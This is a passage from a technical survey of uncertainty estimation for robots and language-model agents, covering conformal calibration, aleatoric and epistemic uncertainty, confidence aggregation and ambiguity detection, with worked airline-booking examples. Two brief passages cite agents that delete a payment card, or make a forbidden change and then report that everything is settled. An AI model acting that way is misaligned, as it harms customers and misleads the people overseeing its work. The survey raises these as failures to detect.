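*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can execute any plan. The method samples its options from the robot's control program, so each is something the robot would attempt. A learned simulator predicts the results of ten such attempts, and a model that understands images describes each result in words. The same model then chooses the description that best fits the request, or "none of the above".

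After conformal calibration, a set with one attempt in it means that the robot acts. With more than one option, the robot asks the user what they meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over the controls, and uses the demonstration to improve its control program. (Some requests can't be met by any action at all, and what an agent should do then is part of the later question of when to ask, check or act.)

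The model tends to overlook "none of the above" when all the attempts look alike. In one of their examples, the user asks for a block to go into the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all the robot's attempts put it in the right-hand hole. The model then confidently picks the right-hand hole and forgets that the user may be left-handed. To prevent this, Yuan and colleagues have it list the possible intentions first and combine them:

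P(option) = Σ_θ P(option | θ) × P(θ | request),

where θ is a possible intention. If the model thinks there is a 10% chance that the user is left-handed, and none of the attempts would suit a left-hander, "none of the above" gets about 10%.

On ambiguous requests, calibration and questions raised the success rate of a real robot arm by 15 percentage points over a similar system without them, a difference of three successes with 20 trials per condition. The guarantee also depends on accurate descriptions of the attempts, so calibration can't correct the error if the simulator wrongly predicts that a block will fit.

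### Several right answers

The user sometimes has no preference between two actions. Ren and colleagues give the example of a request for a soda when there is a Coke and a Sprite on the table. Either choice would be correct, so an agent that gives each a probability of one half isn't missing any information. Oh and colleagues call this solution multiplicity, and list it among the open problems for agents because high uncertainty at a step can mean either that the agent lacks information or that several actions are valid.

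An agent often takes different actions when given the same question again. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran agents built on four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required looking up and combining facts. Depending on the model, an agent averaged 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions per question. Agents were right 82–87% of the time on questions where they used at most two sequences, and 41–65% of the time where they used four or more. Variation is therefore a sign of possible error, but an imprecise one, since many of the runs on varied questions still ended with the right answer. For example, looking up two facts in the opposite order counts as a different sequence but isn't a mistake.

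A robot that mistakes having several good options for uncertainty will ask for help when it doesn't need it. Yuan and colleagues point out that there are many good ways to grasp a cup. They compared their robot with one that called for a person whenever several versions of its control program disagreed about the next movement. In a task with a block and a hole, that robot was under human control for 26% of the steps, compared with 5% for theirs. The comparison slightly favors their robot, because they count a question to the user as a single step.

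Yuan and colleagues avoid some of the problem by merging attempts with the same description, so ten grasps that all put the cup in the left-hand bin count as one option. Merging doesn't help when the results differ but are equally good. In their example of an ambiguous request, "move the cup to a bin", one bin is for clean cups and the other for dirty ones, so it is reasonable for the robot to ask which to use. If the bins were identical, the robot would still find two options in its set and ask, though either would do.

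KnowNo has the same limitation. Ren and colleagues extend the guarantee to tasks with several acceptable actions by scoring each example by the acceptable action the model rated highest. The set then contains at least one acceptable action with the guaranteed probability. But the robot still asks whenever the set has more than one member, so it asks about the Coke and the Sprite. For this case, their theorem guarantees the success rate but no longer guarantees that the sets are as small as possible.

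When some requests have several right answers, the sets can also get larger for requests that have only one. If a model divides its probability evenly among four equally good drinks, each gets 0.25, and the example's score is 0.75 even though the model made no mistake. Enough of these examples raise the cutoff q̂, and the robot then keeps less probable options in every scenario, including the clear ones. Adding up the probabilities of all the acceptable actions before scoring would avoid this, but someone has to know which actions are acceptable.

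A large set therefore has at least three possible explanations, and each calls for a different response. Suppose an airline agent gives equal probability to cancelling a ticket and moving it to Saturday. The agent may not know whether the ticket is basic economy, which it can look up. The customer may have said only "sort it out", so the agent should ask what they want. Or the customer may have said that a refund and a later flight would suit them equally well, so the agent can pick whichever the rules allow. The probabilities are the same in all three cases, and a later section discusses whether measures based on entropy can tell them apart.

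Small sets can also be misleading. The agent that deleted a payment card from one app knew of no reason to do anything except report that it had finished. A set built from its own suggestions would probably have contained only that action, and KnowNo would have let it go ahead. The option "not listed here" protects against this only if the model gives it some probability, which it won't do unless it at least suspects that the other apps store cards as well.

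## Why do confidence estimates for model outputs fall short for agents?

KnowNo takes a robot's confidence from the probabilities that a language model gives to five letters. An agent that handles airline bookings writes free text instead of choosing a letter, and it may take dozens of steps and learn new facts as it works. Researchers have mostly tried to measure such agents' uncertainty with methods that estimate output uncertainty, meaning how likely a single answer is to be wrong, and these methods do not easily extend to a whole run.

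### Token probabilities, repeated samples and stated confidence

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The most common estimate based on these probabilities is the average negative log-likelihood of the L tokens in the output:

NLL = −(1 ÷ L) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier text)

The result is zero if the model gave every token a probability of 1, and it rises as the tokens get less likely. A similar measure averages the entropy at each position, so it also reflects tokens the model didn't choose. Neither requires extra computation by the model, but the company that runs the model has to release the probabilities, and Oh and colleagues note that most leading models don't provide them consistently.

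Averages can also hide an important doubt in a long output. Suppose an agent writes a 400-token message, giving the token for the day of the flight a probability of 0.5 and every other token 0.99. The average NLL is 0.0118, compared with 0.0101 if the day also had a probability of 0.99. The doubt about the day is the only one that matters to the customer, but it raises the average by just 0.0017.

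Another approach is to have the model answer several times and measure how often the answers agree. If seven of ten samples propose cancelling a ticket and three propose changing it, the confidence in cancelling is 70%. More refined versions first group answers that mean the same thing, so that "I've cancelled it" and "Your ticket is cancelled" don't count as disagreement. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, puts the typical number of samples at five to ten, so a run of 30 steps takes 150 to 300 model calls instead of 30. Comparing complete runs is even harder, because an agent can't cancel the same ticket ten times. Disagreement also doesn't necessarily mean error, since agents in Mehta's tests often reached the right answer by different sequences of actions.

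A developer can also tell the agent to state its confidence. Oh and colleagues asked the agent for only the probability, from 0 to 1, that its current response or action was correct. This method works with any model and uses only a few tokens. However, the model produces the number in the same way as the rest of its text, and no theory explains why it should match the agent's actual success rate.

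Stating confidence may also distract the agent from its task. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, compared three sets of instructions across five models and five benchmarks. Agents succeeded in 28.6% of tasks when they stated their confidence at each step, 27.8% when their earlier statements also stayed in the transcript, and 27.0% when they had to rate the clarity of the request as well. With roughly 2,500 runs per set of instructions, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Every agent had to state its confidence, so the comparison cannot show whether doing so lowers the success rate.

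### The aleatoric and epistemic split

A confidence score doesn't reveal whether more information would help. The traditional way to find out is to divide uncertainty into an aleatoric part, which nobody can reduce, and an epistemic part, which more knowledge would reduce. The outcome of tossing a fair coin is aleatoric. Whether the coin is fair is epistemic, because enough tosses would settle it. A popular formula splits the entropy of a prediction Y in this way:

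H(Y) = H(Y | θ) + I(Y; θ)

Here θ stands for the models the learner still considers possible. Aleatoric uncertainty is the conditional entropy H(Y | θ), the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the learner knew which model was right. Epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information I(Y; θ), which measures how much the candidate models disagree.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers' definitions of the two terms contradict each other even in very simple cases. In their main example, a learner has to predict a yes-or-no outcome and has narrowed the possibilities to two models, one in which the answer is always yes and one in which it is always no. A new airline employee would be in a similar position if they had worked out that the company either always or never refunds upgraded tickets, but didn't know which.

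If both models are equally likely, the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model assigns probability 1 to its own prediction, so H(Y | θ) is zero and the whole bit is epistemic, which is the maximum for two outcomes. Other researchers define epistemic uncertainty by how many models remain plausible. The probability of a refund could have been any number between 0 and 1, and only two candidates are left, so the epistemic uncertainty under this definition is close to zero. Some researchers instead use the distance from the training data, so their answer depends on how many similar cases the learner has seen.

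A second employee might consider every refund probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible. Counting models gives this employee the highest possible epistemic uncertainty, while the formula gives only 0.28 bits, so the two definitions rank the employees in opposite order. The first employee may be completely wrong about the next refund but will know the rule after seeing one case, whereas the second needs many cases to learn the refund rate. "Epistemic uncertainty" therefore has at least two meanings, and both measures are useful.

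Researchers also disagree about what counts as aleatoric uncertainty. If someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error remains however much data they collect. Some researchers call this error aleatoric because no straight line could do better, while others disagree because a curve would remove it.

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which estimates of the two rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations from 0.8 to 0.999. Both estimates were about equally good at detecting unfamiliar inputs, which is supposed to be a use for epistemic uncertainty.

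### What a follow-up question changes

The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is also harder to apply once the system can ask questions. Suppose the customer who can't make Friday's flight writes "please sort it out", and cancelling and changing are equally likely. Neither more thought nor more training can reveal which one this customer wants. The uncertainty looks irreducible, and therefore aleatoric, but the agent can remove it by asking the customer a single question.

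Kirchhof and colleagues describe two ways to classify uncertainty that an agent can reduce by asking a question. In the first, the uncertainty at a fixed point in the conversation is aleatoric because the available text doesn't determine the answer, and asking moves the agent to a different point with less uncertainty. In the second, the uncertainty is epistemic from the start because the agent was able to ask. They also cite the engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen, who argued in 2009 that the label is up to the person building the model. On that view, uncertainty is epistemic as long as the agent intends to reduce it and becomes aleatoric when the agent stops asking. If the agent later thinks of another useful question, the uncertainty becomes epistemic again.

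Machine learning researchers had noticed before Kirchhof and colleagues that the categories depend on context. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, point out that describing each case in more detail tends to reduce aleatoric uncertainty and increase epistemic uncertainty. The extra details can separate cases that used to look the same, but the learner needs more data to find out how.

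Baan, Daheim and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, trace the confusion to treating two questions as one: where uncertainty comes from and whether anyone can reduce it. For example, people who label texts for a dataset often disagree. Researchers usually treat this variation as irreducible because it is in the data, but clearer instructions to the labellers would reduce it. Similarly, an agent's doubt about what a customer wants always comes from the request, but the agent can reduce it only while the customer is there to answer.

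Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, work out exactly what someone has to specify before the split has a definite meaning. They measure uncertainty, h, as the loss a decision-maker expects from the action that looks best given what they know. If the decision is a numerical guess and the loss is the squared error, h is the variance. If the decision is a full set of probabilities with a logarithmic penalty, h is the entropy. The split is then

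reducible uncertainty = h(now) − expected h(after unlimited further data)

and whatever remains is irreducible. The result depends on the loss, on how the learner turns data into predictions, and on the policy for gathering data.

Their paper is about learning from data rather than about agents, but the idea also applies to the missed flight. Suppose wrongly cancelling the ticket costs the customer $300 and wrongly changing it costs $20. If the customer is equally likely to want either, changing the ticket is the better choice, with an expected loss of $10. If the agent can ask and the customer answers reliably, the whole $10 is reducible. If the agent can only search the bookings database, which has no record of what the customer wants, none of it is reducible, even though the request and the agent's knowledge are the same.

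Because nobody has unlimited data, Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest estimating how much the next few observations would help, rather than relying on the full split in practice. They also show that the mutual-information formula can give a very inaccurate estimate of how much uncertainty is reducible in the long run, though it is still useful for choosing which data to collect next.

Kirchhof and colleagues still see a use for the terms in training, especially when developers have to decide which examples are worth labelling. The terms also give other researchers a rough idea of what a method is for, as long as its inventors define them and state the estimate's intended use. They would also keep numerical confidence scores, because a program that decides whether to accept an agent's answer can easily compare a number with a threshold. For people, however, they would prefer an explanation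 of which possibilities the agent is considering and what would decide between them.

### A pilot on τ²-bench

In a later revision of a paper first released in February 2026, Oh and colleagues tested token probabilities and stated confidence on τ²-bench. GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 each played the agent once in 114 shop tasks and 114 telephone-support tasks, while Kimi-K2.5 played all the customers. The researchers averaged each estimate over everything the agent wrote in a run, then calculated the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

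| Agent and domain | Success rate | NLL | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, shop | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1, telephone support | 51.7% | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Kimi-K2.5, shop | 44.7% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telephone support | 96.5% | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Most of these scores are not much better than guessing, and those for Kimi-K2.5 in the shop are no better. Only GPT-4.1's scores in telephone support had a statistically significant correlation with success. The last row means very little because a success rate of 96.5% leaves only four failed runs. The pilot didn't include repeated sampling, which Oh and colleagues consider too resource-intensive for long runs, so it doesn't show how well repeated sampling would have worked.

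The scores were no more helpful during the run, since on average they were similar in successful and failed runs from beginning to end. In telephone support, the estimated uncertainty even fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones. This would make sense if agents became more certain after settling on a wrong diagnosis.

All these scores cover only the agent's own text. An estimate for the whole run would also have to cover the customer's messages and the tools' outputs. Oh and colleagues used the agent's model to calculate how predictable the customer's messages were, but the results differed markedly from those of the model that had written the messages. A separate model, instructed to predict the next reply from the customer or a tool, came closer in many cases.

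The pilot is stronger evidence against averaging scores over a run than against the scores themselves. An unusually low score at the moment the agent picks the wrong reservation could be a useful warning, even if averaging hides it. To find out, researchers need to know which steps were wrong, and τ²-bench doesn't record that. Oh and colleagues looked at 44 agent benchmarks released between February 2023 and February 2026. Only four label every turn, ten check certain milestones, and the other 30 judge only the run as a whole. Labelling individual turns takes a lot of work, because a run can last more than a hundred steps and a person may need a couple of hours just to understand the rules of the task.

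### From single steps to a whole run

Someone who has a confidence score for each step but only one result for the run has to combine the scores. Matsnev compares four common rules for doing this. Suppose an agent takes five steps (T = 5) and states confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.95.

| Rule | Formula | Result | Underlying assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | c_T | 0.95 | The final score reflects everything that came before |
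| Mean | (c₁ + … + c_T) ÷ T | 0.81 | All steps matter equally |
| Minimum | the smallest c | 0.40 | One bad step can ruin the run |
| Product | c₁ × … × c_T | 0.28 | Every step has to be right, and errors are independent |

The same run can look safe or hopeless depending on the rule, and none of the rules suits an agent that can resolve its doubts. The 0.4 might come from a point where the agent didn't know which of two reservations the customer meant. If it then asked and got a clear answer, the doubt is gone, but the mean, minimum and product still include it. The last score correctly leaves it out, but that score would also be high if the agent had guessed and carried on. Oh and colleagues criticise existing methods for letting uncertainty build up over a run without subtracting what the agent learns.

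### Carrying uncertainty forward

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, try to give more weight to the steps where an agent may have gone off course. They combine the uncertainty U of each of N steps, based on token probabilities, with a weight W:

U(run) = √[(1 ÷ N) × Σ (Wᵢ Uᵢ)²]

With step uncertainties of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, each given a weight of 1, the result is 0.36. Doubling the middle step's weight raises it to 0.61.

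To set the weights, a small language model measures how far the run has drifted from the original question and how well each observation fits the action before it. A hidden Markov model, which infers hidden states from observable signals, then estimates whether the agent is on the right path, has strayed somewhat or has strayed badly. Developers need example runs labelled with these states to train it. Zhao and colleagues report an AUROC up to 20% higher than with earlier methods. However, they tested agents that answered questions using a search tool. These agents couldn't consult a customer or damage a database, so the result may not apply to a booking agent.

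UProp, a method that Jinhao Duan and others published in 2025, divides uncertainty into what Mao describes as intrinsic and inherited parts. For example, an agent may be sure that it should cancel reservation A if A is the one the customer meant, but inherit doubt from an earlier step about whether A is the right one. According to Matsnev, UProp estimates this dependence on earlier steps from sampled runs, using pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of how much more often two events occur together than they would if independent. Separating intrinsic from inherited doubt is useful, but the sampling again requires the extra computation of repeated runs.

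Mao proposes a cheaper rule that lowers the agent's confidence when a tool returns something unexpected:

c(now) = δ × c(step) + (1 − δ) × c(before) × γ

Here c(step) comes from the token probabilities of the current reasoning, and δ is a fixed weight. The factor γ is in effect the probability the model assigned to the type of result that came back, such as a success or an error. With δ = 0.4, a step score of 0.9 and an earlier confidence of 0.8, the new confidence is 0.79 if the model gave the result a 90% probability, and 0.41 if it gave it 10%. Since γ is never above 1, an observation can lower the confidence carried over from earlier steps but can't raise it. Mao's confidence results so far come from multi-step reasoning problems, not from agents.

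*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty to change what the agent does. The concern is that once a mistake enters the transcript, the agent treats it as a fact in later steps. The paper redefines the traditional terms, using "aleatoric uncertainty" for randomness in the environment and "epistemic uncertainty" for weakness in the agent's reasoning or knowledge. An ambiguous request doesn't fit neatly into either category.

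In their method, the agent writes down its confidence and an explanation after each step, and both stay in the transcript. An agent that has noted "I'm not sure this is the right drawer" can then take the doubt into account later. If its confidence falls below a threshold, the agent must address its own concerns before acting. It generates three new proposals, and the score of each distinct action a is

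S(a) = (1 ÷ 3) × (sum of the confidences of the proposals for a).

Suppose two proposals are to cancel, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and a third is to change the ticket, with a confidence of 0.95. Cancelling scores 0.50 and changing scores 0.32, so the agent cancels, even though the proposal to change the ticket had the highest confidence. If the best score is below the threshold, the agent rereads the whole transcript and tries again.

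The full method raised success from 63.6% to 74.3% on the household tasks in ALFWorld and from 29.3% to 42.9% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Keeping the confidence statements in the transcript, without the extra reflection, raised it only to 65.7% and 31.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting the agent reconsider. But an agent that reconsiders can also become more confident in a bad plan. Zhang and colleagues found that confidence often rose more in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded.

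Matsnev's experiments include a fairly clean test of carrying confidence forward. In both conditions, agents stated their confidence and explained it at every step. The only difference was whether these statements stayed in the transcript. The results for ALFWorld, with 100 tasks per condition and the AUROC based on the last score, were:

| Model | Success, not kept | Success, kept | AUROC, not kept | AUROC, kept |
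|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 57.5% | 68.5% | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 72.9% | 70.8% | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.7 | 83.1% | 70.9% | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 45.1% | 38.9% | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44.4% | 33.3% | 0.86 | 0.72 |

Keeping the statements helped GPT-5.1 on both measures and hurt the other four models on both. Some of the differences in success could be due to chance, since each condition had only one run per task. But given this pattern, developers have little reason to expect an agent to benefit from reading its own earlier confidence statements. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on the model's ability to express uncertainty. They found this ability weaker in models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, but the models that did worse here are much larger.

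### Run length can look like confidence

A product of step confidences shrinks with every step, even if the agent is equally confident throughout. Ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60, and 50 steps give 0.08. If failed runs tend to be longer, the product will predict failure without containing useful information about the agent's doubts.

Matsnev tested this by multiplying random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each step, instead of the stated confidences. A second test used 1 divided by the number of steps. The table shows the AUROC for GPT-5.1 in ALFWorld, WebShop and REAL, a set of tasks on copies of 11 real websites. "Kept" again means that earlier confidence statements stayed in the transcript.

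| Test | Last | Mean | Minimum | Product | Random product | 1 ÷ steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, not kept | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| ALFWorld, kept | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| WebShop, not kept | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| WebShop, kept | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| REAL, not kept | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
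| REAL, kept | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

On ALFWorld, the product of the confidences predicts failure with an AUROC of at least 0.91, but the number of steps predicts it slightly better, and replacing the confidences with random numbers works about as well. On WebShop, the real confidences do a little better than the replacements, so they may contain some extra information. On REAL, none of the products is much better than guessing.

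The paper defines its product as a geometric mean, which takes the T-th root, but the reported numbers fit only a plain product. For long runs, the geometric mean of such random numbers is about 0.37. But on ALFWorld, where the agent succeeded in 57.5% of tasks, the random scores differed from the success rate by an average of 0.565, so they must have been close to zero. The warning therefore applies to plain products. A true geometric mean should be much less sensitive to length because of the root.

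Other rules may still pick up length indirectly. Matsnev's prompts number the earlier steps in the transcript, so a model can lower its confidence just because the run is long. Length may also help explain why Zhang and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.91 on ALFWorld from the last confidence score of an ordinary agent, far above anything in the τ²-bench pilot. They stopped every run after 50 steps, and an agent that is still looking for a mug at step 50 has an obvious reason to doubt that it will succeed. A customer-service agent, by contrast, can fail by making a forbidden change and telling the customer that everything is settled, in which case the end of the run looks normal.

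The results in the table also depend heavily on the rule for combining scores. When the transcript leaves out the earlier statements, switching from the mean to the last score raises the AUROC on ALFWorld from 0.65 to 0.85 but lowers it on REAL from 0.53 to 0.42. A researcher who tries all four rules and reports the best one can make a method look much better without improving its confidence scores. Comparisons between methods are fair only if researchers choose the rule in advance or on separate tasks.

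### Overconfidence

An agent's confidence estimates can rank its runs well and still be far too high. To measure calibration, Matsnev groups runs by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its success rate. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of runs in each group. If an agent's stated confidence is 90% in each of 100 runs and 60 of them succeed, the error is 0.30.

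Every method that Matsnev tested was overconfident with all five models and on all five benchmarks. For GPT-5.1, the calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66. In an extreme case, DeepSeek-v3.2 succeeded in only 1.9% of tasks on REAL with a calibration error of 0.80, which means its average confidence at the end of a run was about 81%.

Matsnev suggests that an agent that has just chosen an action tends to justify it rather than criticise it. Oh and colleagues propose that a growing transcript full of noisy observations inflates the agent's stated confidence. Both explanations could be true, and neither paper tests them against each other.

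In ALFWorld experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that keeping confidence statements in the transcript reduced the calibration error of the last score from 0.31 to 0.11. When Matsnev used the same approach with GPT-5.1, the error was at least 0.24. The experiments differ in their details, but the gap suggests that an approach that produces good calibration in one setup may not do so in another.

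Overconfident scores can still be useful for ranking, for example to decide which runs a person should check first. Developers need results from past runs to correct the scores before using them as probabilities, and also to set a threshold. Zhang and colleagues used trial data to choose their thresholds, usually between 0.8 and 1, and found that about 0.9 gave the best balance between success and cost. But GPT-5.1's calibration error varied so much between benchmarks that a threshold suited to household tasks could miss most failures on a real website.

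## Can an agent tell where its uncertainty comes from?

A low confidence score may be a good reason for an airline's agent to pause, but the agent still has to choose between asking the customer and opening the booking. Several methods try to identify the source of the uncertainty as well as its size. Most compare what a model does under different readings of the same request. A simpler method has the model give separate scores for the request and its own action.

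### Several readings of one question

"Who is the president of this country?" has no definite answer until someone names the country, so even a model that has learned every president's name will spread its probability over many names. A model asked a clear question about an obscure treaty may spread its probability just as widely because it hasn't learned the answer. The entropy of the answers can be the same in both cases.

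Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, proposed a way to separate the two. A language model writes several clarifications of the question, such as "'This country' refers to the US". The model under test then answers the question repeatedly with each clarification attached, and the method groups answers that mean the same thing. With Y for the answer and C for the clarification, the total uncertainty splits into

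H(Y) = I(Y; C) + H(Y | C).

The mutual information I(Y; C) measures how much the answers differ between readings, and the conditional entropy H(Y | C) measures how much they vary within a reading, on average. If there are two equally likely readings and the model names a different president with certainty under each, I(Y; C) is 1 bit and H(Y | C) is 0. If the model instead gives the same two names equal probability under every reading, I(Y; C) is 0 and H(Y | C) is 1 bit.

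This is the traditional formula for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, with readings in place of candidate models and the two labels swapped. Disagreement between models counts as epistemic, but Hou and colleagues call disagreement between readings aleatoric, since training can't teach a model which country the user meant. They call the uncertainty within readings epistemic only if ambiguity is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty, and a question with several right answers breaks that assumption. "Name a French president" is clear, yet a well-informed model can still give many different answers.

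In tests with GPT-3.5, the disagreement between readings identified ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, with an AUROC of 0.72. The plain entropy of the answers and the model's own rating of the ambiguity both reached only 0.55. On AmbigInst, a set of unclear instructions that Hou and colleagues made, the method reached 0.81. When they replaced the generated clarifications with those supplied in the datasets, the scores rose to 0.90 and 0.97. This suggests that the method works well if the readings are right, and that the main difficulty is finding them.

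Newer models haven't made it easier to tell where uncertainty comes from. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with Phi-4 and Llama 4 Maverick in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, using GPT-4o to write the clarifications. The AUROC was 0.63 and 0.60 on AmbigQA, and 0.72 and 0.70 on AmbigInst.

Walha and colleagues also replaced the grouping of answers with a matrix of the similarity between every pair. Grouping treats two answers as either the same or different, although "extremely high" is closer to "somewhat high" than to "low". They divide the matrix by the number of answers and calculate the entropy of its eigenvalues. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s) ÷ 2 and (1 − s) ÷ 2, so the entropy is 1 bit if the answers are unrelated (s = 0), 0.47 bits if s = 0.8, and 0 if they are identical (s = 1). This change raised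 the AUROC on AmbigInst to 0.86 for both models, but on AmbigQA only to 0.69 and 0.60. Agents would need a different measure of similarity, because the commands to cancel reservation A and reservation B are nearly identical as text but do different things.

### Readings the model doesn't know

Sampling can only produce readings that the model is able to generate. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *What Is a Clarification?* with the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one, but a model may be able to give only one of these answers. They therefore distinguish world ambiguity, the number of correct answers to a question, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers the model can give.

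Tang and colleagues' method estimates model ambiguity by having the model list all plausible answers several times. The model then writes a clarified question for each answer and responds to that question. An answer stays on the list only if the model reliably gives it again. If no answers remain, the model should decline to answer, and if several remain, it should ask what the user meant. Tang and colleagues compared this method with four earlier ones, including clarification ensembling, and found that most of the earlier methods detected model ambiguity about as well as guessing.

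Under this policy, the model should give an answer if it is the only one that remains. This is reasonable when the model has no alternative to offer, but a user who meant the 1967 film gets the wrong name, and nothing prompts the model to warn them. An airline's agent can make the same mistake if its possible interpretations of "sort it out" don't include giving the seat to a brother. Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that a model can consistently return a false answer, and that its behaviour then looks just like knowledge.

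### PROUR: comparing actions instead of answers

Li and colleagues counted 19,022 uncertain steps in τ-bench and attributed most of the missing information to the environment. Their method, PROUR, is designed to choose the right source at each step. It adapts clarification ensembling to agents by comparing the next action under different readings of the customer's goal.

At each decision, a language model reads the conversation and proposes a goal, such as "I want to take a later flight". It does this five times, without seeing its earlier proposals. For each goal, it then suggests four next actions, each consisting of a tool's name and the values to enter. The method discards invalid actions, merges duplicates and puts the rest on one list. Finally, the model calculates how probable each listed action is under each goal. With K for the number of goals, pₖ for the action probabilities under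 goal k, and p̄ for their average, the two parts are

between goals = H(p̄) − (1 ÷ K) × Σ H(pₖ)

within goals = (1 ÷ K) × Σ H(pₖ).

Li and colleagues call the first quantity aleatoric and the second epistemic, using the words only as labels for the source of the missing information. If the uncertainty between goals exceeds a threshold, the agent asks the customer. If it doesn't, but the uncertainty within goals exceeds a separate threshold, the agent checks the environment. Otherwise, it acts. The agent tests for uncertainty between goals first because it may not know what to look up until it knows what the customer wants. For example, searching for Saturday flights is of little use if the customer wants a refund.

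With only five samples, the method can easily miss a less likely goal. If the model proposes a goal 10% of the time, that goal will be missing from all five samples in 59% of cases (0.9⁵).

### Three cases

A simplified version with two sampled goals and two actions shows what the split can detect.

In one case, the customer has written only "sort it out". If the goal is "I want a later flight", the model is certain to change the ticket, and if it is "I want a refund", the model is certain to cancel. Averaging over the two goals gives a 50/50 split between these actions, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy is zero when the goal is known, so the whole bit comes from not knowing which goal the customer has.

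In another case, a customer with flu wants a refund on an economy ticket, and the agent doesn't know whether they have insurance. The sampled goals are "I want my money back" and "I want to cancel because I'm ill". Under both goals, the model gives a 50% probability to cancelling and 50% to telling the customer that it can't. The average distribution again has an entropy of 1 bit, but so does the distribution under each goal, so the difference is 0 bits.

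Now suppose a customer has said that two Saturday flights would suit them equally well. The model gives each flight a 50% probability, however it phrases the goal.

| Case | Between goals | Within goals | PROUR's choice | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sort it out" | 1 bit | 0 | Ask the customer | Ask the customer |
| Insurance unknown | 0 | 1 bit | Check the booking | Check the booking |
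| Either flight will do | 0 | 1 bit | Check something | Book either flight |

The last two rows have identical numbers, but only the insurance case contains a fact worth checking. No threshold can separate the two cases, because any threshold that lets the agent book the flight also lets it guess about the insurance.

Model errors can also produce the same numbers. Suppose the customer booked at 3 p.m. yesterday, it is now 2 p.m., and the model fails to work out whether 24 hours have passed. It splits its probability evenly between cancelling and refusing under every goal, although all the facts are in the conversation. The agent lacks a correct calculation rather than a fact, and checking helps because PROUR's verifier can redo the calculation. If the model makes the same mistake every time, both quantities are zero and the agent goes ahead.

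So the uncertainty within goals is whatever uncertainty remains after a goal is chosen, including uncertainty from missing facts, equally good actions and weaknesses of the model.

The uncertainty between goals can also come from how the model writes the goals, rather than from doubt about what the customer wants. The instructions tell the model to write one specific goal each time and not to list alternatives, so for the indifferent customer it might write "I want the morning flight" once and "I want the evening flight" the next time. Each goal then fixes a different action, so the uncertainty between goals rises from 0 to 1 and the uncertainty within goals falls from 1 to 0. PROUR would then ask the customer a question they have already answered.

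The list of actions also includes lookups. In the insurance case, a good agent would see that it has to open the booking first and give that action nearly all the probability. The uncertainty within goals would then be close to zero, and PROUR would let the agent open the booking. That result is fine, but the score measures doubt about the next action rather than ignorance of the world, so it can be zero even when the agent knows exactly which fact it is missing.

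### Other ways to divide the remainder

Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, try to divide uncertainty more finely. They change one thing at a time and measure how much the answers vary. For input ambiguity, they reword the question five times. For gaps in knowledge, they compare five versions of the model, each given slightly different extra training. For the randomness of text generation, they ask the same model the same question repeatedly.

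These measures don't add up to a total. Taparia and colleagues point out that an ambiguous question can also make repeated answers more varied, so one cause can raise two of the scores. The score for input ambiguity is also questionable, since the rewordings are supposed to keep the meaning. One of their example questions is which Lloyd Webber musical opened in the US on 10 December 1993. The question has one meaning, but it scored 0.72 because the model answered different wordings differently. Asking the user what they meant wouldn't fix that weakness in the model.

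The score for gaps in knowledge predicted wrong answers to trivia questions no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50 for both Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 27B. Variation between versions of a model may be a poor sign of missing knowledge when all the versions learned from nearly the same data.

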